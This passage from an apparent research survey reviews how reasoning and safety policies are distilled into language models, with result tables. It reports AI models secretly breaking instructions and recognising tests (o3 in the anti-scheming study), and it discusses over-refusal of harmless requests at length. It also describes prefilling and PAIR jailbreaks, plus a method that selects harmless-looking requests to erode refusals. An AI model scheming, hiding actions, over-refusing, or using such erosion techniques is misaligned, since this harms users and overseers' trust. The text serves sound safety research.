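Written steps can also make a problem learnable, even if the finished model no longer writes them. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at k hidden positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the hidden positions are 1, 3 and 4, the answer for 10110 is 1, because all three of those bits are 1.

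Learning this directly from questions and answers is difficult because a nearly correct guess looks no better than a bad one. A model that uses positions 1 and 3 but misses position 4 agrees with the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, as a coin flip would. With 20 bits and 9 hidden positions, there are 167,960 sets to choose from. Parity is provably hard for algorithms that learn only from statistical averages over the data, which researchers often use as a model of gradient-based training. (Linear algebra can find the positions from error-free examples, but that is a different kind of algorithm.)

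The written steps are running parities. With ⊕ for adding two bits and keeping the remainder after division by 2, they are

z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₃

z₃ = x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄

For 10110 the steps are 1, 0, 1. The first step always equals bit 1 and matches any other bit only half the time, so the model can pick out position 1. Once it has z₁, it can pick out position 3 in the same way, and then position 4.

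Training then removes z₁, and the model has to predict z₂ from the bits alone. Its weights already pick out position 1, so it only needs to find position 3. Each later stage adds one more position. The proof uses a simplified one-layer transformer whose final output is

output = σ( Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ )

where σ is 0 at even whole numbers, 1 at odd ones, and follows straight lines in between. By the end, the weights are −1 at the hidden positions and 0 elsewhere. For 10110 the sum is −3, which is odd, so the output is 1.

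The theorem covers training in stages, each using one batch of data and a number of gradient steps T proportional to d. If the batch size is at least a constant times d³·log(kT/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the model first learns to write every step correctly and, after the last stage, gives the right answer immediately for all 2^d inputs. The running time grows polynomially with d and log(1/δ).

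Unlike most of the counter models, this one works on every input. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to σ, which they built into the network. σ gives the right remainder for any total, however rare, whereas the counter models had to learn the remainder rule from data. The theorem shows that a model can use its written steps to reach a solution that direct training would not find efficiently, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network will find a solution that generalises.

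### Earlier attempts to absorb reasoning

An early method copied the teacher's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained one network to predict a teacher's activations while it writes out its working, and another to answer using those predictions. With this method, GPT-2 Medium got 96% of five-digit multiplications right without writing any steps, compared with 2% after ordinary training on the answers.

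In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) replaced this with the gradual removal that Tsilivis and colleagues later studied. GSM8K, in the table below, is a set of school word problems.

| Model and task | Trained on answers only (%) | Steps absorbed (%) | Steps written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nine-digit multiplication | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 38 | 51 | 68 |
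| Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K | 28 | 31 | 74 |

The method preserved nearly all the benefit of written steps in multiplication but less than half of it on the word problems. The multiplication problems used for evaluation had numbers of the same length as those in training, so even the 99% result satisfies only the first of the four tests.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used a method close to context distillation with hard labels. They had Llama-2-70B-chat write intermediate text before answering questions, discarded that text, and fine-tuned the same model on the answers alone. For most tasks, they kept only answers that agreed across repeated attempts.

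On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the model scored 30.0% when it answered directly, 44.5% when it first rephrased the question, and 98.0% after distillation. But fine-tuning the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way as the distillation data, raised the score to 69.5%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the rephrasing.

Yu and colleagues' distillation method failed on GSM8K. The model scored 52.8% with written reasoning and 7.1% after distillation, about the same as when it answered directly with eight examples in its prompt. Removing the reasoning gradually, as Deng, Choi and Shieber did, might have worked better, but this is unclear from the two studies because they differed in other ways. Deng, Choi and Shieber used a different model and about 378,000 training questions, while Yu and colleagues had 7,461.

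Yu and colleagues trained one of their students to choose the better of two replies by copying a slow method that scores each reply on several criteria. They trained it on requests from one collection and tested it on another, MT-bench, where it agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow method and 28.1% for the model before training. The task was the same in both collections, so the result shows transfer only to new requests, not to a new task.

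### Longer problems and a different order

A model can do well on longer problems and still depend on a regularity in its training data. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch to solve chains of equations without writing any steps. A three-step problem might be

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b

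and the model must immediately give c, which is 9. All results are remainders after division by 23.

When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It was not trained on longer problems, but it still solved 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. The researchers also replaced some of the model's internal activations with those from a slightly different problem, to see which ones affected the answer. The results suggest that the model computed each intermediate value and used it in the next step.

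Shuffling the equations in the training problems lowered accuracy on five-step problems to about 40%, and the errors followed a pattern. The table shows five-step problems with the equations in their original order.

| Equations that subtract a variable | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |

The model had apparently learned to combine the numbers using the signs written in front of them. In the example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 should count as negative, and the right answer is −1, or 22 after taking the remainder. The overall figure of about 40% is an average over one kind of problem that the model solves and another that it almost never solves.

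GPT-4o (2024) showed the same weakness when it had to answer directly. Its accuracy on three-step problems dropped from nearly 100% to about 30% as more of the equations subtracted a variable. None of these models had internalised written steps through distillation, so the study shows what can go wrong when a model reasons without writing out its steps, whatever its training method.

Success on longer problems is only limited evidence of a general method. In the ordered problems, each step used the variable from the equation just before it, so the model never had to search for the variable it needed. Changing the order of the equations would have tested whether it could do so, but adding steps did not.

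### Rationales and unseen tasks

To test transfer to new tasks, developers have to leave whole tasks out of training. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) did this with 34 Chinese datasets in 11 task types, such as classifying topics and detecting an author's stance. They gave a large model each question with its correct label and had it write a rationale, which produced about 250,000 in all.

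The researchers trained Qwen1.5 models on every task type except one, then tested them on the omitted type. One group of models learned only the labels, while the other also learned to write the rationales, as separate training examples with their own loss. In the test, both groups gave the label without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the average score over four left-out tasks.

| Model size | Untrained | Labels only | Labels and rationales |
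|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| 1.8 billion | 40.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 62.0 | 73.2 | 74.3 |

Rationales helped on all four tasks at every size, but the average benefit shrank from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 1.1 for the largest. Training on the labels of other tasks had a larger effect than the rationales at every size. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so the 1.1-point benefit could be chance. Some left-out tasks were also very similar to tasks in the training set. For example, reading comprehension and reading comprehension with common sense counted as separate tasks.

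The way the rationale was used in training mattered more than whether it was used at all. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained and tested on the same task. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5 with labels only, 84.4 when it learned to write the label followed by the rationale in a single answer, and 88.8 when the label and rationale had separate losses. They explain that long rationales otherwise dominate the loss, so the model learns too little about the label.

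In all these runs the student was trained to write the rationale, and no teacher had the rationale in its prompt. The study shows that rationales can improve transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't test whether context distillation has the same effect. In context distillation, the student may never have to write the rationale, so it could learn less from it. But when only the answer is scored, there is no long rationale competing with the label as a target, which could be an advantage.

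### Consequences of distilled facts

A model that has learned a fact properly should be able to draw conclusions from it. Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues tested this with context distillation in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023). The context is a one-sentence definition of something the model doesn't know, such as a new television series. A language model writes five continuations of the definition, and training minimises the forward KL on these continuations, counting only the tokens after the name of the new thing.

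The test questions require the model to draw inferences from the definition. If the definition says that *Dracula* is a horror series, the model has to complete "Dracula makes me" with a word such as "scared" instead of "athletic". To check whether training damaged the model's other knowledge, the researchers also measured accuracy on similar questions about other things. The table shows both scores for two small models.

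| Training | GPT-Neo 1.3B: new / other (%) | GPT2-XL: new / other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 / 34.1 | 32.9 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7 / 18.3 | 62.9 / 24.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the definition and continuations | 66.5 / 28.8 | 59.4 / 33.8 |
| Distillation, model's own continuations | 61.8 / 32.6 | 58.2 / 31.4 |
| Distillation, continuations from GPT-3.5 | 65.9 / 32.5 | 65.3 / 28.7 |
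| No training, definition in the prompt | 60.0 / 34.1 | 64.1 / 32.9 |

Distillation did about as well as putting the definition in the prompt, and it damaged other answers much less than fine-tuning on the definition alone. It is unclear whether distillation works better than fine-tuning on the continuations, because each method did better on the new questions with one of the two models.

The continuations also complicate the result. A continuation about a horror series could easily mention frightened viewers, and the student would then have practised the conclusion the test is meant to check. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may have added information that wasn't in the definition. The runs with the model's own continuations are less open to this objection, but those continuations could also state a conclusion.

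This was the easier of the study's two tests because its questions follow almost directly from the definitions. Overall, Padmanabhan and colleagues still report a robust gap between having information in the prompt and having it in the weights.

Conclusions that combine two facts are harder to draw. A model that learns that a scientist works at a certain institute, and separately that the institute is in Oslo, may answer questions about each fact but fail to say which city the scientist works in. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reviews studies in which models that knew the separate facts still needed training on questions that combined facts. Models had particular difficulty when the two facts came from different paragraphs of the training text. A teacher with both facts in its prompt could provide this training, but only if someone writes questions that need both.

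*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) applies context distillation to documents of several paragraphs instead of single sentences, and to models already trained to follow instructions. It measures accuracy on tasks about the new documents and how far accuracy on general tasks falls. To test whether the model can infer what follows from the documents, the first measure should separate questions that the documents answer directly from questions that require an inference.

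### A test protocol

The following steps would show how far a rationale-distilled model generalises:

1. Before training, set aside whole tasks, including close relatives of the tasks that remain.
2. Write longer problems. If the training questions need up to three linked facts, the test could include questions that need four or five.
3. Change something other than length, such as the order of the premises or the mix of answers, and report each kind of problem separately. An average would have hidden the pattern that Lin and colleagues found.
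4. Write questions about the consequences of the rationales, and check that no training text already states the answers.
5. Train the answer-only control described earlier alongside the rationale-distilled model.
6. Test the original model on the same questions, with and without a rationale in its prompt.

The last step shows how much the rationale helps when the model can read it. Developers can then calculate what share of that help the student has kept:

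share kept = (student − original model) / (original model with rationale − original model)

The scores below are invented.

| Test | Original model (%) | Original model with rationale (%) | Answer-only student (%) | Rationale student (%) | Share kept by rationale student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | 50 | 80 | 71 | 74 | 80% |
| Longer problems | 30 | 75 | 38 | 39 | 20% |
| New tasks | 45 | 70 | 46 | 55 | 40% |

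On new questions, the student trained on explanations keeps most of its benefit, but the answer-only student does almost as well, so the explanations add little there. They add almost nothing on longer problems. The best evidence that the student learned something from the explanations comes from the new tasks, where it beats the answer-only student by nine points.

The share can mislead if the rationale hardly helps the original model, since a small denominator exaggerates small differences. It is also hard to interpret if the rationale states the answer, because the original model can then copy it. Removing the final answer from the test rationales reduces this problem.

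Developers should also test the original model when it writes its own reasoning before answering. On unfamiliar problems, this may be a more useful comparison than supplying a rationale, because users can also have the model reason first. If the original model is more accurate this way than the student is when it answers immediately, distillation has saved time but reduced accuracy.

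## Distilling safety rules and principles

Unlike a worked solution, a safety policy can apply unchanged to every request. A student with enough capacity can therefore match the teacher fully, as with Anthropic's fixed prompt in 2021. But the student also copies the policy's side effects on the teacher, such as shorter answers.

Several methods choose the policy text according to the type of request, so the teacher's context also reveals whether a request is harmful, which the student has to work out for itself. Suppose 20% of a group of borderline requests are labeled harmful, and the student can't tell which. The teacher refuses with probability 0.98 when the label is "harmful" and 0.02 when it is "safe". A student that minimizes the forward KL refuses 21% of these requests, while one that minimizes the reverse KL refuses 9%.

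Researchers test safety-trained models on harmful requests, harmless requests, and general ability. They call refusals of harmless requests over-refusal, and the loss of general ability the safety tax.

### OPSA: choosing the refusal prompt

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies on-policy self-distillation to reasoning models in a method called OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model. Its prompt labels each request as harmful or safe, and requires it to refuse harmful requests but forbids it from refusing safe ones.

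To find a good refusal prompt, they had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and measured each one's flip rate, the share of harmful requests that the frozen model answers unsafely without the prompt and safely with it. They then trained students with three of the prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Refusal prompt | Flip rate (%) | Harmful answers after training, HarmBench (%) | Harmless requests refused, WildBenign (%) |
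|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 11.0 | 73.0 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 71.3 | 11.4 | 24.8 |
| Strongest | 77.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 |

In all three models tested, prompts with higher flip rates led to fewer harmful answers. Fu and colleagues' own figures show that refusals on WildBenign also rose between the weakest and strongest prompts, from 0% to 19.0% in Qwen3-1.7B and from 4.1% to 16.5% in a DeepSeek model, although they write that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly. The flip rate can't detect over-refusal, since a prompt that made the teacher refuse everything would get the highest possible score. They also measured the flip rate on HarmBench requests, so that benchmark is not independent of the choice of prompt.

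The main comparison used 40,000 requests and five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One baseline, SafeChain, fine-tunes the model on a larger model's answers. Another, ThinkSafe, uses a refusal prompt to have the model write refusals, then fine-tunes it on those refusals without that prompt. The table averages the published scores over the five models.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning and code (%) |
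|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 |

The safety tax was 0.4 points with OPSA and 3.5 with ThinkSafe. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the student's own text. But OPSA also uses soft targets, and only its teacher had a prompt that marked harmless requests as safe. That prompt could explain OPSA's lower over-refusal. Fu and colleagues trained each model once with each method.

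The gap between teacher and student was largest in the first ten tokens of an answer, where a model usually commits to helping or refusing. This fits the results on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. OPSA resisted these attacks better than ThinkSafe in all five models, and in two of them no prefilling attack succeeded. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five.

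The training requests come from WildJailbreak, which also supplied two of the five safety tests, including WildBenign. The other three tests use separate collections, but the researchers did not leave any category of harm out of training.

### PolicyAlign: training from a written policy

New safety rules often appear as documents before anyone has collected examples of good answers. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train directly from such documents:

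1. Rewrite the policy as a system prompt. For general safety, they used a risk profile for generative AI from the US standards agency NIST.
2. Have a strong model such as GPT-5.4 write requests that violate the policy.
3. Keep the requests on which the policy changes the model's answer most.
4. Train the student on its own answers with the reverse KL. The teacher sees the policy, and its weights slowly follow the student's.

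For the third step, the model answers each request once without the policy (y) and once with it (y′). The score is

score = (1/|y|) · log p(y | request) − (1/|y′|) · log p(y′ | request)

where p is the student's probability without the policy. If the student gives its own answer an average log-probability of −0.4 per token and the teacher's refusal −2.1, the score is 1.7. A high score means that the policy changes the answer a lot, though not necessarily for the better. With Qwen2.5-7B, choosing requests by score instead of at random raised the share of attacks blocked from 74% to 88% on WildJailbreak and from 72% to 84% on Fortress, two jailbreak tests. Over-refusal stayed about the same.

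| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks succeeding, WildJailbreak (%) | Attacks succeeding, Fortress (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 62.3 | 61.0 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.3 | 43.2 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 13.7 | 17.8 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 12.4 | 15.4 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The student blocked more attacks than the model with the policy in its prompt and refused fewer harmless requests. A perfect copy of the initial teacher would have done neither. The training requests may explain both results, because all of them violate the policy. The teacher nearly always refuses plain harmful requests, and the student may generalize these refusals to disguised requests that the teacher fails to refuse. The student is also never trained to copy the teacher's caution on harmless requests. The teacher also changed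 during training, which may have contributed.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional codes of conduct for medicine, law and finance. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5.

| Field | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Law | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| Finance | 4.29 | 2.21 |

The finance model still answered 99.3% of harmless requests, compared with 85.6% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 46.0%.

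Wu and colleagues describe these results as generalisation to new domains, but they tested each model in the field whose policy it was trained on, so only the requests were new. The medical safety test defines safety by the American Medical Association's principles, which are also the training policy. Testing transfer would require training a model on one field's policy and evaluating it on another's.

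### COPSD: when a constitution shortens the answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, applied a constitution, a set of general safety principles, to models that read images and text. In a pilot study, they distilled the constitution into Qwen3-VL-4B with the reverse KL. The model became safer, but judges found the original model's answers more helpful about three times out of four.

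The distilled model's answers were shorter, more uniform and more cautious than the original model's. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and the objections to them, while the distilled model first refused, then gave a short statement that the training is cruel. The distilled model's answers shared few words with the constitution, so it was not just repeating the text.

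Wen and colleagues explain this as "geometric leakage". They treat an answer as a point with two coordinates, its expressiveness and its degree of safety violation s. The two directions are not at right angles, and ρ measures how they overlap. When s exceeds a limit, the constitution pushes the answer back, and this also changes its expressiveness at a rate of approximately

v = ρβη / (1 − ρ²) · max(0, s − limit)

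where β is the weight of the constitution and η the strength of the penalty. If ρ is negative, v is too, so pushing an answer towards safety also makes it less expressive. But they don't measure ρ, so the formula describes the problem without testing the explanation. There is a simpler account that also fits their measurements. The constitution makes the teacher write short, cautious answers, and the student learns to do the same. The distillation has then worked as designed, and the fault lies in the teacher.

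Their remedy, COPSD, first fine-tunes the teacher with the constitution in its prompt. For general requests, the targets are the original model's own answers. For safety requests, the targets come from stronger models. The original model rewrites these answers, and the researchers sample from them to match its usual length. This trains the teacher not to shorten its answers when it is given the constitution. In the second stage, this teacher scores the student's own answers, again with the constitution in the teacher's prompt.

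The table compares the methods on Qwen3-VL-4B. The first two columns show how often judges preferred each model to the untrained one, so 50% means no difference. VLGuard tests both harmful and harmless requests.

| Training | Safety wins (%) | Helpfulness wins (%) | Safe on VLGuard (%) | Harmless requests answered, VLGuard (%) | MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 | 95.0 | 74.8 |
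| Constitution only | 64.5 | 25.0 | 91.7 | 96.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned teacher, no constitution | 62.1 | 62.7 | 74.3 | 94.0 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 | 95.1 | 51.8 | 57.3 |
| COPSD | 77.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 94.8 | 72.7 |

COPSD restored helpfulness and kept most of the model's ability in visual mathematics (MathVista). It was somewhat less safe on VLGuard than distilling the constitution directly, which had reached 91.7%. Part of the gain in helpfulness probably comes from the stronger models' answers. The first stage is sensitive to its settings. Fine-tuning the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two reduced the safety wins from 77.8% to 55.7%, and leaving out the original model's answers lowered the MathVista score from 72.7% to 64.6%.

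The researchers matched the constitution to the category of each safety request and left it out for general tasks. They did not test rules that were absent from training. The first two columns come from BeaverTails-V, a dataset that also supplied some of the training requests, so VLGuard is the better test of new requests.

### EOPSA: supervision that fades

A teacher with a refusal prompt can usually steer an answer to safety if it takes over early, but it is less able to once the student has written a long harmful passage. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measure this in *EOPSA* with a rescue rate, the share of answers that an automatic judge rates safe when the student writes the first t tokens and the teacher finishes. The rate fell steeply as t increased.

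Their method therefore limits the student to 128, 256 or 1,024 tokens, using the longest limit at which the teacher rescues at least 75% of answers. They repeat the measurement every 50 steps. In a run with Qwen3-1.7B, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens at step 50.

EOPSA also drops most tokens from the loss. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence, but the researchers classified 71% of those tokens as unrelated to safety. The method keeps a position only if the two copies' most likely tokens suggest a change towards safety, for example if the student would write "First" and the teacher "But". It checks this using word lists that a language model prepares before training.

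| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests blocked (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Reasoning and code (%) | Tokens trained on per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | – |
| Self-distillation on all tokens | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 654 |
| OPSA | 88.7 | 10.6 | 59.9 | 797 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 7 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of tokens. The length limit alone raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 83.5% to 86.1%, while token selection alone raised it to 89.2%. When Liu and colleagues trained on 2% of tokens chosen at random, the model blocked 80.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.3% for the 2% with the largest divergence and 90.0% for their own selection. This supports the earlier point that a large divergence often reflects style.

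The method also worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the share of harmful requests blocked rose from 74.0% to 99.7% and the average reasoning score changed by only 0.3 points. It did not always reduce over-refusal. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 14.6% of harmless requests after EOPSA, compared with 12.6% after OPSA. As with OPSA, the training requests come from WildJailbreak, which is also one of the four tests of harmful requests, and the researchers did not hold out any rule or category of harm.

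Liu and colleagues normally freeze the teacher. In a separate experiment that trained on all tokens, they replaced it with the current student every 100 steps. This amplified both the refusal prompt's effect on harmful requests and its harm to reasoning. The share of harmful requests blocked rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but the reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%.

### How harmless contexts can undo safety training

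A teacher that is updated along with the student can make a model less safe when it is given other contexts. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly distilled two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4. The teacher was always the current student with a short text added to its context. Both models initially refused or safely answered all 20 harmful training requests.

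They tried three fixed texts: "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". Before training, none of these made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. The experiments used two forms of distillation:

- In the on-policy version, the student answers without the text. The teacher then sees the text as feedback on that answer, and training minimises the reverse KL on the student's tokens.
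- In the off-policy version, the teacher sees the text before it answers, and training minimises the forward KL on the teacher's tokens.

The researchers used an automatic judge to measure how often the models complied with 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, none of which appeared in training. After only 80 to 120 updates of off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3. With "I like Owls", compliance reached 89% in Phi-4 off-policy and 73% in Qwen3 on-policy. The control text lowered compliance or left it about the same. Results on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, followed a similar pattern.

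They also replaced the fixed text with comments from a simulated user. Another model, told to be positive and accept refusals, played this user, and its first comments praised Qwen3 for refusing. Compliance still rose to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. One weakness of this test is that the simulated user also praised harmful answers once they appeared, so its later comments may have encouraged more of them, though those comments can't have started the change.

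The table shows how compliance in Qwen3 depended on the training requests, with "Excellent" as the text. It was 31% before training.

| Training requests | Off-policy (%) | On-policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88 | 49 |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84 | 48 |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72 | 14 |
| Harmless only, specially selected | 83 | 53 |

Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause misalignment by themselves. For the last row, the researchers searched for requests that would. They first defined J as the average log-probability per token of harmful answers minus that of safe answers, using harmful answers from an already misaligned model. For each harmless request, they then estimated how much one training step would raise J:

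score = (gradient of J) · (change in the weights from that step)

They trained on the highest-scoring requests and repeated the search as the model changed. This shows that training on harmless-looking requests can undo safety training, but it doesn't show that an ordinary dataset would.

#### What changed in the model

The models' predictions moved further from the original model's with each round, mainly in the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training is often concentrated in those tokens, as Fu and colleagues also found. The researchers suggest that the extra text slightly shifts these tokens and that repeated distillation amplifies the shift.

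An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model begins a compliant answer with probability 0.01, and the text adds 0.1 to the log-odds. A student that matches a frozen teacher stops at a probability of 0.011. If each new student becomes the teacher and the text keeps adding 0.1, the probability passes 0.5 after 46 rounds.

But this can't be the whole explanation. The texts initially left compliance unchanged or lowered it, so repeating that effect should not have made the models less safe. Either the texts' effect must have changed as the weights did, or it must have included something from the start that the compliance tests did not detect. The result also differs from subliminal learning, in which the teacher has the trait from the start.

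Accuracy on school mathematics and following instructions did not decline, so a developer who tracked only general ability would have missed the change. If training continued long enough, the answers broke down, for example by repeating the feedback.

The effect also grew with model size. Compliance rose by 64 points in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 but fell in the 0.6-billion version. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts.

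These figures show how severe the problem can become rather than its typical severity, because for each setting Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the checkpoint that looked most misaligned on separate validation questions, excluding models with too many broken answers. The off-policy version of training had a larger effect, but the source of the answers may not be the reason, since the two versions also differ in the KL direction and in where the text appears.

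#### What reduced the effect

In the off-policy test with "Excellent", freezing the teacher prevented the rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on the original 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance. The comparison suggests that the repeated updates to the teacher caused the rise, since the initial answers were safe in both cases.

Adding harmless requests was less reliable. In Qwen3, it reduced the effect, and with 15 harmless requests out of 20, the on-policy model ended up safer than the original. In Phi-4, on-policy compliance was no higher than 57% with harmful requests only, but at least 75% with every mixture, and it reached 98% when half the requests were harmless. The training settings differed between these runs, so the harmless requests may not have caused the increase, but they didn't prevent misalignment.

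OPSA and the standard version of EOPSA use frozen teachers, while PolicyAlign's teacher follows the student slowly for 50 to 100 steps. All three also tell the teacher to refuse or avoid harm, as the control text does. The result is therefore a more direct warning for developers who repeatedly distil user feedback or other contexts unrelated to safety. They would need to test refusals after each round, even if the context and the first answers look harmless.

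### Keeping the reasoning about the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced a different approach, which trains the model to reason in writing about a policy that is no longer in its prompt. First, a reasoning model reads a request and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which also sees the policy, selects good examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers without the policy in the prompt. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, during which the judge again sees the policy.

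The fine-tuning stage resembles context distillation with hard labels, except that the targets include the reasoning about the rules, so the model has to recall a rule and apply it to the request. This takes extra tokens for each request, but people can see which rule the model cites. Students in OPSA and EOPSA may also reason before they answer, but their loss doesn't specifically reward stating a rule.

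In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to rules against secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. OpenAI's o3 model took these covert actions in 13% of test cases before training and 0.4% afterwards. Many of the test situations differed from those in training, so this is a stronger test of transfer than the four distillation studies. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounted for some of the improvement.

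STAR-1, another method of this kind, fine-tunes models on 1,000 examples of reasoning guided by safety policies. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, STAR-1 blocked 88.3% of harmful requests but refused 22.8% of harmless ones, while EOPSA blocked 91.2% and refused 6.2%. STAR-1's examples come from a stronger model, so the comparison does not show whether writing out the rules caused the extra refusals.

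### What laboratories have stated

Meta used context distillation in the safety training of Llama 2 in 2023, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note. OpenAI states in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models (August 2025) that it used deliberative alignment to teach them to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. *PolicyAlign*, which comes partly from a Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports research on open-weight models but does not state that Alibaba uses the method in its products.
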